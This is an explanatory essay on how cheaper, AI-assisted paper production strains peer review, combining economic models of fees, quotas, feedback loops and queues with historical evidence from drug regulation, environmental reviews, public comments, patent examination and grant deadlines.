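A fee at one journal may only move submissions to other journals. In Fourie's model of five ranked journals, a paper is submitted 1.94 times on average if half the rejected authors try again after each rejection, and up to five times if all of them do. A fee at the top journal saves referees' time only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reports. The model can't determine how many would, because Fourie had no data on where rejected papers go.

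### Quotas and what authors know

Lawford says that Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) derive the best fees and capacity for journals that are receiving more submissions because of AI. Lawford instead compares a fee with a personal quota that produces the same number of submissions.

Give every author ten manuscripts, with values drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and let each submit two. Authors who can rank their own work choose the best two. With *M* manuscripts and *K* permitted submissions, the expected average value is

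1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

which is 0.86 here. If AI gives each author twenty manuscripts, the average rises to 0.93 and reviewers still receive two papers per author. Under a quota, then, cheap production can improve what arrives even if most of the additional manuscripts are poor.

A fee does slightly better than the quota if all authors mind it equally, because an author with four excellent papers can submit them all and one with no good papers submits none. When the fee is set so that authors submit two papers each on average, they submit every paper worth more than 0.8, and the average value of a submission is 0.9. This advantage disappears if half the authors mind the fee 15% less than average and half mind it 15% more. Those who mind it less submit everything above 0.68, or 3.2 papers each, while the others submit only what exceeds 0.92, or 0.8 papers each. The average value falls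 to 0.86, the same as under the quota.

The difference gets worse as authors have more manuscripts. With sixteen manuscripts per author, the fee needed to hold total submissions steady is so high that the more fee-sensitive half submits nothing. This half is shut out completely only if the value of papers has a maximum and the two groups differ clearly in their sensitivity to the fee. Without a maximum, the more sensitive authors would occasionally have a paper valuable enough to justify the fee. The fee also works better than in this example if the authors with the best work are the least sensitive to it.

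A quota requires less judgment from authors than a fee does, because they need to know only which of their papers is better, not how likely it is to succeed. Some evidence suggests that they do know. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the review scores did. But a quota on papers per author doesn't limit the number of authors, and authors can submit their extra papers to venues without a quota. Lawford suggests combining a quota, to make authors choose among their papers, with a fee, to limit total submissions.

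### How overload feeds on itself

Lawford's comparison leaves out any effect of the load on the reviewing itself. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model that effect. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of all papers, and a very large journal publishes the rest. Authors have an imprecise idea of how good their papers are, and they try the elite journal if

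chance of acceptance × extra reward from publishing there > cost of submitting

If the reward is 100 and the cost is 20, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. Authors of weak papers with a 10% chance go straight to the large journal, so much of the selection happens before any reviewer sees a paper. Suppose submissions then rise for some outside reason. The editor has to ask more of the good reviewers or recruit less qualified ones, so review becomes less accurate and a weak paper's chance rises to, say, 25%. Its author now submits it, which makes the reviewers busier and review even less accurate.

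A drop in the cost of submitting can also start the loop. If AI halves that cost to 10, any paper with more than a 10% chance of acceptance is worth submitting. *AI and Publication Commons* models this route, in which AI-assisted submissions overload reviewers at leading journals and make review less accurate. A temporary surge can have lasting effects, because it makes reviewing worse, and poor reviewing keeps attracting speculative papers after the original cause is gone.

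Additional journals give authors more attempts at publication. Bergstrom and Gross model an extreme case with unlimited elite journals and authors who know the exact quality of their work. Only the best papers are worth submitting, and all of them are eventually accepted. The weakest of these has a 20% chance of acceptance each time, so on average its author makes five attempts and spends 100 to gain 100. Authors have already sorted the papers by deciding which to submit, so review's only function here is to reject good papers often enough to deter authors with worse ones.

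*A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes an earlier simulation in which more submissions improved a journal up to a saturation point and made it worse beyond that. The effect also depends on who submits. In the simulation reported in *Science Utopia?* (2026), growth in the number of researchers left each active reviewer with 2.07 reviews after ten years, close to the baseline of 2.25, because the new authors also reviewed. An AI system that lets existing authors write twice as much adds papers without adding reviewers.

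The loop depends on review becoming less accurate as the load rises. Bergstrom and Gross assume this, but some evidence points against it. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) mentions an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which reviewers disagreed about as often in 2021 as in an earlier round with a fifth of the submissions. A growing conference can recruit reviewers from its authors, though, so this result may not apply to a journal that depends on a fixed group of specialists.

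### What could break the loop

When a single journal has its own reviewers, Bergstrom and Gross find that rejecting some papers at the editor's desk benefits everyone in the cases they computed. Reviewers get fewer papers, authors waste fewer submissions and readers get better articles. The benefit shrinks as the editor's first impressions become less reliable. Journals that share reviewers tend to reject too few papers this way, because each gets the full value of another report while all of them bear the loss of the reviewer's time. (Bergstrom and Gross have a simple formal model of this sharing problem, but they did not model how authors would respond to several journals with different policies.)

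Paying reviewers would let journals recruit more of them when submissions rise. In experiments, modest payments have made review faster, at least in the short run. But payment may discourage people who review out of a sense of duty and consider their time worth more than the amount offered. Journals can also avoid repeating work that reviewers have already done. A journal that rejects a paper can pass its reports to the next journal, and an editor can judge a revised version without sending it out again.

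Charging fees or requiring more work to submit should also break the loop, but Bergstrom and Gross are wary of both, because fees favour authors with institutional money and burdensome requirements delay publication. They also conjecture that a journal acting alone would lose its best authors, who have little trouble getting accepted elsewhere, and attract weaker ones hoping for less competition. The remaining option would be to lower the rewards for publishing in selective journals, which no single journal can do.

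*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* shows that a journal can even improve what it publishes by discarding some submissions at random before review. The journal loses a few good papers but judges the rest more accurately, and the gain exceeds the loss if accuracy is sensitive enough to workload. The feedback loop depends on the same assumption, so in a field where workload hardly affects accuracy, the loop does not arise and a lottery does not help.

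These remedies depend on reviewers reading the papers. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models reviewers who can have AI write a plausible report instead. Once the AI is good enough, their effort collapses suddenly rather than declining gradually. Before that point, editors should tighten acceptance standards to discourage wasteful polishing; after it, they should loosen them.

### When endorsement rewards substance

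A journal's standards also influence what authors spend their time on. *Certification under Cheap Generation*, by Martin Bichler and Ram Gopal, compares a journal with a platform that runs the same technical checks but doesn't have reviewers endorse a paper's significance. Authors divide their effort between substance (what the paper establishes) and presentation. Reviewers read imperfectly, and presentation may influence them.

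Their first theorem gives the condition under which the journal gets more substantive work out of authors than the platform does:

reviewers' weight on polish / their weight on substance < κ / ρ

Here κ measures how much effort presentation takes, and ρ measures how much time spent on presentation gets in the way of substance. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and reviewers give polish half the weight of substance. When κ is 1, the limit on that weight is 10, and the journal does good. If AI reduces κ to 0.04, the limit falls to 0.4, and the same reviewers now draw authors away from research. When polish took more effort, a reviewer swayed by good prose did little harm because few authors could exploit it. Counting excess polish as a waste in itself lowers the limit further.

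The theorem covers any rule that combines substance and polish into a single score, including a fixed acceptance quota. It depends more on the assumption that polishing with AI still takes time away from research. If authors can polish a paper by pressing a button, ρ falls along with κ. At ρ = 0, polish no longer displaces any substantive work, and the problem disappears unless polish is a waste in itself. Making polish easier lowers substantive effort only if κ falls far enough relative to ρ, and Bichler and Gopal have no measurements of either.

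There is some evidence that presentation matters to reviewers. In reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference, a one-point higher presentation score was associated with a higher overall rating. In 2024 and 2025, this association was 37–41% as strong as the association between the contribution score and the overall rating. The same reviewer gives all these scores, and good presentation also makes evidence easier to assess, so the figures don't measure how much polish alone sways reviewers.

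### Why ignoring polish becomes more valuable

Bichler and Gopal's second theorem shows why reviewers may still care about polish once everybody can have it. Among genuine papers, more capable authors produce more of both substance and polish, so a reviewer who can't judge substance perfectly is right to treat polish as a clue to it. As polish becomes easier to produce, the difference in polish between strong and weak authors can widen, and the clue then deserves more weight. But once authors know that reviewers use it, they put still more effort into polish.

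A journal can avoid this by committing in advance to ignore presentation. In one example, reducing κ from 2 to 0.3 raised the weight that reviewers would rationally give polish from 0.03 to about 0.45. Ignoring polish then increased substantive effort by about 0.31 per unit of an author's ability, up from 0.003. Ignoring presentation makes selection less accurate because it discards useful information, but the loss is small if reviewers read carefully. The journal could implement the commitment with a form that requires reviewers to state the contribution and the evidence for it before they recommend a decision.

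This advice can fail when insignificant papers are more polished than genuine ones and common enough to make polish a bad sign. Reviewers who adapt will then hold polish against a paper, which protects both the authors' incentives and the value of the endorsement better than ignoring polish does. An editor therefore needs to know how common and how polished the insignificant papers are before choosing a rule. Bichler and Gopal derive these results for reviewers who weigh the two signals linearly, and leave open what happens when reviewers judge in other ways.

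### How credibility can collapse

An endorsement is valuable to an author only if most of the papers that carry it are good. Bichler and Gopal define a journal's *credibility* as the share of its endorsed papers that are genuine. High credibility attracts good authors, and the journal needs their submissions to keep its credibility high.

Their numerical example can be scaled to a journal that handles up to 150 papers in a period and has 100 potential genuine authors. In the example, reviewers endorse junk as readily as genuine work.

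| Junk papers | Genuine papers | Genuine share of endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | 91% |
| 40 | 73 | 65% |
| just under 68 | about 29 | about 30% |
| just over 68 | 0 | 0% |

As the number of junk papers rises to 68, good authors leave gradually because the wait grows and the endorsement loses value. Slightly above 68, too few remain to make the endorsement worth the wait, so they all leave. Removing a few junk papers doesn't bring them back, since nobody wants to be the first to return to a journal without credibility. A temporary shock can also drive all the good authors away when there are fewer than 68 junk papers. With 40 junk papers, the journal collapses if genuine submissions ever fall below about 7, while with 10 the threshold is about 1.

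This trap exists only if reviewers sometimes endorse junk. If they never do, more junk only lengthens the queue. The number 68 comes from parameters that Bichler and Gopal chose for illustration, and they don't claim that every journal will reach such a point. In another of their examples, the junk levels off at under 20 papers, and the journal survives however easy it becomes to generate papers. They also assume that review capacity stays fixed while submissions surge, and that authors have a single alternative to the journal.

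An editor who looks at the quality of genuine papers might not notice a growing problem. Longer waits drive away the less capable genuine authors first, so those who remain are better on average. The journal's genuine papers can therefore improve while science as a whole gets less substantive work.

### When faster checking still means longer waits

AI can take over some of the checking, and this raises the number of files that the same reviewers can handle. Bichler and Gopal treat the human reviewers as a queue. If they can handle μ files a month and *M* files reach them, the expected time in review is

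*T* = 1 / (μ − *M*)

months. The wait depends on the spare capacity, not on the speed of the reviewers alone. Take reviewers who can handle 10 files a month, and suppose AI doubles this to 20 while submissions triple.

| Files a month before | Wait before | Files a month after | Wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 days | 12 | about 4 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 15 | 6 days |
| 6 | 7.5 days | 18 | 15 days |
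| 7 | 10 days | 21 | grows without limit |

If submissions start at 6 files a month, AI adds capacity for 10 more, but 12 more arrive. The *net capacity gain* is therefore −2 files a month, and the wait doubles. Doubling capacity and tripling submissions lengthens the wait only if reviewers were already busy more than half the time, which is presumably true of most institutions that complain of overload. The formula gives unrealistically short waits in days because it treats a whole journal as one desk, but any queue with little spare capacity behaves similarly.

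Only submissions that reach a person add to reviewers' workload, so AI can also help by screening some out first. What it should screen for depends on the mix of weak submissions. Suppose a journal receives 100 flawed papers and 300 that are correct but trivial. A tool that catches another 10% of the flawed papers spares reviewers 10 papers, while one that catches another 10% of the trivial papers spares them 30. Checking proofs, code and statistics would not remove any of the trivial papers, because they would pass. The reduction in workload is larger if detection also discourages people from submitting.

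Triage meant to remove trivial papers sometimes removes genuine ones too. Bichler and Gopal first assume that this never happens, then drop the assumption. Without it, triage still shortens the queue, but it improves the journal's credibility only if it removes a larger proportion of the junk that reviewers would have endorsed than of the genuine papers. A shorter wait is therefore poor evidence that triage has improved credibility.

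The errors may be tolerable if several people do the first screening of each paper. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models a process in which researchers sort short summaries in sets of ten, and twenty researchers see each paper's summary. Even if each quick judgment is twice as noisy as a full review, the process accepts 90.5% of good papers (those ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%). At three times the noise, it accepts 85.8%. Quick judgments do well partly because a single full review is not very accurate either. In the model, its correlation with quality is only about 0.54. We don't know how noisy judgments based on summaries would be in practice. A researcher can also gain by ranking a competitor's summary low, unless the organisers prevent competitors from judging each other's summaries.

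*Fighting Fire with Fire*, a UC Davis Graduate School of Management summary of a model of journal operations, reports that an AI assessment can improve the system even if it is noisier than a human reviewer's, because it can relieve reviewers of routine work and leave them more time for the rest. This holds only if the assessment is reliable enough and reviewers don't simply adopt its verdict, which would mean repeating its mistakes.

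## Evidence from before generative AI: longer files and overloaded reviewers

Several of the models above depend on the assumption that overloaded reviewers make worse decisions, and the page example depends on the assumption that an institution will ask for longer files when writing them takes less work. Generative AI is too recent to have left a long record of either, but earlier technologies also made documents easier to produce. Offices got photocopiers in the 1960s, word processors in the 1980s and electronic filing from the 1990s. Each made it easier to send reviewers longer files but didn't help them read much faster.

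### Drug applications

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The agency had two months to decide on each application. By the end of 1940 it had received 2,752 applications, according to an FDA table.

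The early files were short. According to an often-repeated comparison, the company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for an expectorant in 1948 and 72,200 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968, in 167 volumes that went to the agency by truck. The comparison exaggerates the trend, because an anaesthetic needs more testing than an expectorant. But later files were also huge. In the early 1990s, the FDA photographed a medical officer reviewing an application that filled several shelves.

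Photocopiers arrived between those two Parke-Davis applications, but a change in the law explains more of the growth. Thalidomide, a sedative sold to pregnant women in many countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, according to the FDA's *New Drug Application*. To do this, companies had to run controlled trials and include every patient's records in the file. Advances in toxicology and statistics also gave regulators more to ask for. Photocopiers made this material cheaper to send, but companies still had to find patients for the trials.

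The number of applications fell as the files grew. The FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* records 349 applications in 1950 and 75 in 1970. A demand for higher quality would ideally reduce the number of applications, but the new law can explain at most part of this decline. Applications had already fallen from 606 in 1955 to 262 in 1961, before the law, so something else was also reducing them.

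The evidence that the requirement was worth having is stronger. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts reassess the drugs it had cleared on safety alone. By 1984 it had finished with most of the 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective.

### Environmental impact statements

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, US federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The most detailed version of this study is an environmental impact statement. The agency writes the statement, often with consultants, and the public, other agencies and sometimes a judge read it.

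Regulations from 1978 recommended that the text of a final statement normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for an unusually complex project. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019), the White House office that oversees the process, examined 568 projects whose final statements appeared between 2013 and 2017. The average draft was 586 pages and the median was 403. Only a quarter had 288 pages or fewer. The comparison with the recommended limits is rough, because those apply to the text of the final version, but most of these projects were probably not unusually complex.

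The statements also took a long time. The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found that 1,161 of them took an average of four and a half years from the announcement of a study to the decision. In 1981 the same office had advised agencies that even a large energy project should need only about twelve months. These figures don't measure how much of the delay came from writing and reading, since a project can also wait for money or for a survey of nesting birds.

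Lawsuits gave agencies a strong reason to write more. Opponents of a project can ask a court to reject a statement because it left something out. An extra chapter reduces that risk, and word processors made extra chapters easier to produce. The added length didn't always protect agencies in court. Regulators approved an 88-mile railway in Utah in 2021 after producing a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate because it had not fully examined the effects of oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025 and told judges to defer to agencies about how much detail to include.

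In 2023 Congress turned the old recommendations into legal limits of 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, and set a two-year deadline. The page limits exclude citations and appendices, so an agency worried about a lawsuit can move material to an appendix instead of cutting it, and anyone looking for a weakness in the analysis still has to read that material.

When the White House office proposed stricter limits in its own regulations in 2020, a group of law professors objected to "arbitrary time and length limits" in a draft comment posted by Legal Planet (2020). They argued that the statements inform officials and the public before the government irretrievably commits resources, and let people comment on decisions that affect them. A limit could well remove information that somebody needs, but a statement that nobody has time to read doesn't inform the public either.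 Page counts don't show which pages were useful. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) considers several factors that may affect length. Attributing the growth to word processors would require comparable counts going back to the 1970s and a way to separate the effect of word processors from that of the lawsuits.

### Millions of comments

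Before a US agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments from anyone. Electronic filing let people comment with a few clicks, and campaign groups began supplying letters for supporters to sign. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules about how internet providers treat traffic. The New York attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of the fake comments using software that made up names and addresses.

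Those numbers overstate the burden on reviewers. Software can group identical letters, so officials need to read only one copy. Agencies also don't decide by counting votes, so they don't have to analyse an argument again each time someone repeats it. The fake comments did more harm to the claim that the comments showed what the public thought. Checking whether each signatory existed would have taken far longer than reading the letters.

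*Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* views campaigns more favourably. Influencing national policy requires the capacities of an organised group, so any voice ordinary people have in regulations comes through public pressure campaigns. On this view, an agency would be wrong to treat a mass of similar letters as junk. It could record their number as a sign of public concern and reserve its experts' time for comments that contain new evidence.

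### Wagner on filter failure

A few long technical submissions can take more of an agency's time than a million postcards. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how American law encourages long submissions like these. It concerns Environmental Protection Agency regulations on pollution and toxic chemicals, where most of the dispute is technical.

The agency must consider everything it receives. If it overlooks an important objection, a court may strike down the regulation, so staff have good reason to document an answer to every point. A company that leaves an argument out of its comments may be unable to use it in court later, so its lawyers put everything in. Nobody has to pay for the time others spend reading what they write. Wagner calls this lack of incentive to be brief *filter failure*.

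The result may be *information capture*, in which a participant gains control of a decision by making it too much work for others to keep up. Suppose a manufacturer files 2,000 pages that take an expert 100 hours to read. The agency and any environmental group that wants to reply must each spend those 100 hours. If the manufacturer then files a supplement and asks the agency to reconsider, a group with one part-time scientist will probably drop out. The agency then hears mainly from the manufacturer, and no opponent is left to point out which of the 2,000 pages are irrelevant.

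None of this requires corrupt officials. Wagner stresses that it can happen when staff are determined to resist pressure, and even when nobody intends to overwhelm them. An agency can be captured this way simply because it is busy, whereas the old theory of regulatory capture assumed that it sympathised with the industry.

Wagner's argument complicates the model in which longer files deter weak applicants, because that model depends on people with good cases being able to produce pages more easily. In a dispute over a regulation, the people who can produce pages most easily are those with the most lawyers and engineers, whether or not they are right, so a longer record favors the parties with the most money.

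Cutting companies' submissions could produce worse regulations, because companies know things the agency doesn't, such as how a chemical plant works and what a new filter would cost. Wagner therefore proposes making participants process their information before passing it on, without stopping them from communicating it. Courts could also defer more readily to an agency when a balanced set of interests has taken part vigorously, instead of asking mainly whether the result is reasonable. That would give the agency a reason to keep the record readable, but it may also give a group that dislikes the regulation a reason to stay away so that participation looks unbalanced.

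Wagner makes a convincing case about incentives, but doesn't measure how much shorter records would improve decisions. An essay from the Niskanen Center argues that procedural rules can worsen the problems they are supposed to solve. Wagner's reforms could do the same, since they are procedures too.

### Scannell and the cautious regulator

Growth in files is more worrying if requirements rise without good reason or remain after the reason has gone. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues argued that drug regulators demand more after each drug disaster or failing by a company, and seldom relax those demands later, even when they could do so safely. Scannell and colleagues called this the *cautious regulator* problem.

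Officials have understandable reasons to keep old tests. They are easy to blame if they drop a test and a drug then hurts somebody, but when a useless test delays a good drug, the patients who would have benefited rarely find out. One example in the 2012 article is the Ames test, which looks for chemicals that cause mutations in bacteria. Scannell and colleagues suspected that it now adds little to safety but still eliminates some useful drugs.

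The article tried to explain a decline in the productivity of drug research. The number of new drugs the FDA approves per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to Scannell's later account for the OECD. Scannell also warns that studies of well-known companies can mislead. Companies get attention after a success, which is partly luck, and then tend to return to the average, so a sample of them will show falling productivity even if the industry's is steady. The hundredfold figure avoids this particular problem because it uses approvals and spending across the whole industry.

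Regulation is only one of the causes Scannell and colleagues proposed. New drugs also have to compete with a growing catalogue of effective older ones, and companies may have spent too much on drug-discovery methods that don't work very well. We can't attribute the whole decline, or any specific share of it, to longer applications.

Evidence requirements also don't always last. Regulators approved the first AIDS drugs on less evidence than usual, and in 2022 Congress removed a requirement for animal tests. Some added requirements are worthwhile, as the discovery after 1962 that a thousand drugs were ineffective suggests. A fair version of Scannell's claim is that removing a requirement takes deliberate effort, while adding one after a scandal does not.

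Thalidomide shows that a new requirement may be poorly suited to preventing the disaster that prompted it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the American market, because companies did not commonly test on the strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger, and the trials in an average application of the time might have been too small to detect it in newborn babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by finding the safety evidence inadequate and asking for more until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. Her requests worked because she had read the file and knew what was missing.

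### Whether examiners read what applicants sent

Histories like these can't establish whether longer files help reviewers, because laws, science and technology all changed at the same time. Patent offices offer a more direct test. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office must compare each invention with the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications that show what people already knew. Applicants must disclose any relevant prior art they know of, and the examiner then searches separately.

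In *Do applicant patent citations matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013) checked whether examiners used the documents applicants gave them. They read the correspondence for a random 1% of the patents that the office issued in 2007, more than 1,500 in all, to see which documents the examiner had relied on to reject or narrow a claim. Examiners rarely used the applicants' documents and relied almost exclusively on those they had found themselves.

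Cotropia and colleagues show most securely that examiners didn't substitute applicants' searches for their own. The demand for disclosure also appears to have produced more paper without improving review, but there are other explanations. Applicants can read the prior art they disclose and write their claims to avoid it, in which case the disclosure has served its purpose before the examiner sees it. The sample also contains only granted patents, so it leaves out any application that was completely defeated by a document the applicant disclosed.

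Budens, the head of the examiners' union, said in Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study* that examiners always look at searches by foreign patent offices but search again anyway, because their own office holds them responsible for all the prior art. Budens also admitted that examiners rarely have enough time and often receive large amounts of irrelevant prior art.

The flood of documents has a legal cause similar to the one Wagner describes. Courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately hid an important document, but applicants face no comparable penalty for sending a hundred unimportant ones. Lemley and Budens disagreed about much else, but both thought that refining this rule could improve examination.

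In a study of all US patents from 2001 to 2003, examiners added 63% of the citations on average and supplied every citation in 40% of patents, according to Frakes and Wasserman's review, *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*. Another study in the review found that applicants disclose more prior art for their more important inventions. This suggests that applicants put in effort when a patent is worth defending, although it doesn't show that examiners read what they disclose.

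### What examiners do with less time

Patent examiners also provide the best evidence about reduced review time. *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (Lemley and Sampat, 2009) studied 9,960 applications from January 2001, on which examiners spent about 18 hours each. More experienced examiners granted more patents, as did those who usually cited less prior art. Experienced examiners may have been careless, beginners may have rejected too much, or people who stay at the office for years may have been more generous to begin with.

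In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman separated these explanations by comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Each time the office promotes an examiner to a higher pay grade, it expects the same work in 10 to 15% less time. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so a newly promoted examiner gets the same sort of applications as before but fewer hours for each. The study covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.16 million applications.

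| Pay grade | Hours per application, simple field | Hours per application, complex field | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with some power to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
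| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The simple field in the table is compound tools, and the complex one is artificial intelligence. Examiners at grade 14 have about half as much time as those at grade 7 and grant 10 to 19 more patents per hundred applications. Across all grades, the office granted 68% of applications. In the later review, Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every examiner as much time as those at grade 7 would reduce the grant rate by about a fifth.

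The errors go in one direction, toward granting patents, because the law requires the office to grant a patent unless the examiner can state a reason not to, and finding a reason takes time. Obviousness takes the most work to show, because the examiner may have to combine several old documents. After promotion, examiners searched less and made fewer obviousness rejections. An institution that rejects by default, such as a selective journal, might instead wrongly reject submissions when its reviewers are short of time.

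Besides changing the hours, promotion raises examiners' pay, and the top two steps let them approve work without a colleague's signature. But grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which didn't bring that power, and pay rises within a grade didn't have the same effect. Examiners' grant rates jumped when they reached grade 14 and then drifted down, ending more than 5 percentage points lower after nine years in the grade. That decline is hard to explain if experience simply makes examiners more lenient.

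The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the additional patents are bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman tested it using inventions whose owners had also sought patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents that US examiners granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed there. This is reasonable evidence of lower quality, though a foreign rejection doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid.

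Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, gives a more favourable account of senior examiners. Working with Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu, Wilson-deGrazia used the patent office's internal data to study applications that examiners allow at the first response. Senior examiners do this more often, and much of the increase came from *examiner's amendments*, in which the examiner proposes a correction to the claims and allows the application once the applicant agrees. Examiners learn to do this with practice, and it saves months of correspondence. Wilson-deGrazia found no loss of quality from this learning, but did find a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at grade 14.

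These results can be reconciled because Wilson-deGrazia studied quick allowances, while Frakes and Wasserman studied all final decisions. An examiner may become better at fixing good applications and still have too little time to find what is wrong with bad ones. The amendment study gives good reason not to assume that every fast decision is careless, but it doesn't explain why inventions approved after an examiner's promotion did worse abroad.

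Even if short reviews let through bad patents, longer ones may not be worth the money. Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that most patents never matter to anyone, so it is cheaper to let courts examine the few that do. That argument is weakest where a single bad patent is expensive. For example, patents on secondary features of drugs, such as a new coating, can delay cheaper generic versions. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) examines how far giving examiners more hours could improve the quality of these patents.

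Besides giving examiners more time, a patent office can limit the number of rounds an applicant gets. A US applicant who receives a "final" rejection can pay to continue, so granting the patent is a surer way to clear the file. Frakes and Wasserman found that when the backlog grew, the office granted more patents in the technologies where applicants were most likely to come back. *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* (Matcham and Schankerman, 2023) models the negotiations between applicants and examiners using detailed data on examiners' decisions. In the model, limiting the number of rounds greatly improves screening. The paper also finds that examiners care about getting the answer right for its own sake, a motivation that a system rewarding only speed could weaken.

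Bergstrom and Gross's feedback loop needed review to get worse as reviewers got busier, and at the patent office it did.

### Drug decisions near a deadline

By the late 1980s the FDA took more than two years to review a typical new drug. In 1992 Congress passed a law under which companies pay fees, the agency uses the money to hire more reviewers, and reviewers aim to finish within a fixed time. The original targets were six months for urgent drugs and twelve for the rest.

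In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched in the two months before a review deadline. Compared with similar drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a serious warning on the label.

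Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs had to be withdrawn, the central estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline, with an interval from under 3% to about 36%. In the same journal, FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in the data and maintained that drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems.

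*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other political scientists, again found more withdrawals, serious warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved shortly before a deadline. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

Differences between the drugs could also explain this pattern. A reviewer with doubts about a drug may keep working on it until the last permitted week, so the drugs that reach the deadline would be riskier however well the agency examined them. Drugs approved after the deadline were presumably at least as troublesome, and their inclusion in the comparison group weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Because drugs were not assigned to deadlines at random, Frakes and Wasserman's comparison of the same examiner before and after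 a promotion is much stronger evidence that time pressure itself changes decisions.

The FDA also had last-minute rushes before 1992. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Approves 15 of 21 New Molecular Entities in December*, the agency approved 71% of 1987's new drugs in December, compared with only two of 14 in 1983. Statutory deadlines therefore changed when the rush happened, and perhaps how large it was.

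A different incentive can smooth out such a rush. The patent office used to judge examiners mainly by two-week quotas, but in 2011 it added bonuses based on how long applications had been waiting, measured daily. Frakes and Wasserman (2024) found that the bunching around deadlines then almost disappeared. Spreading the work evenly doesn't give examiners more hours, however. Frakes and Wasserman also note that under continuous pressure, examiners may lose the flexibility to give hard cases more time.

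### Grant proposals without a deadline

Some research funders have tried removing deadlines for applicants. The US National Science Foundation traditionally invited proposals once or twice a year. Researchers often submitted proposals that weren't quite ready, because missing the deadline meant waiting months for the next one.

In 2015 the foundation let researchers apply to four of its earth science programmes at any time. Eric Hand reported in *Science* the following year that proposals had fallen by 59%, from 804 in 2014 to 327 between April 2015 and March 2016. The 327 proposals cover only eleven months, so the annual fall was closer to 56%. An earlier trial in a smaller programme had halved submissions.

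The effect is surprising for a change that neither banned submissions nor charged for them. If the programmes could fund 160 grants, the chance of success would have risen from 20% to about 45%, and reviewers would have had more than twice as long for each proposal. The most likely explanation is that the deadline itself had been prompting researchers to submit. Without it, some presumably felt less pressure to finish proposals for weak ideas, and others spent longer on good ones.

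It matters a great deal which of these happened, but we can't determine that from the count of proposals. The count compared one year with the next in a single field, without a control group. Some of the fall may have come from researchers postponing their proposals. The change would also not have been worthwhile if the people who stopped applying were those with heavy teaching loads, who could find time to write only when they had a deadline. To find out, the foundation would need to compare the quality of proposals before and after the change, and to follow the researchers who didn't apply.

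## Journals, preprint servers and funders: submissions and new rules

Elsevier, the largest publisher of scientific journals, used to expect submissions to grow by less than 10% a year. Submissions to its roughly 3,000 journals rose 20%, from 3.5 million in 2024, according to Elsevier's press office, to 4.2 million in 2025, according to the company's *Advancing human progress together*. Published articles grew about half as fast, from 720,000 to 795,000. The head of RELX, Elsevier's parent company, told investors in *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) that submissions in the first half of 2026 were again more than 20% higher than a year earlier and published articles were 7% higher.

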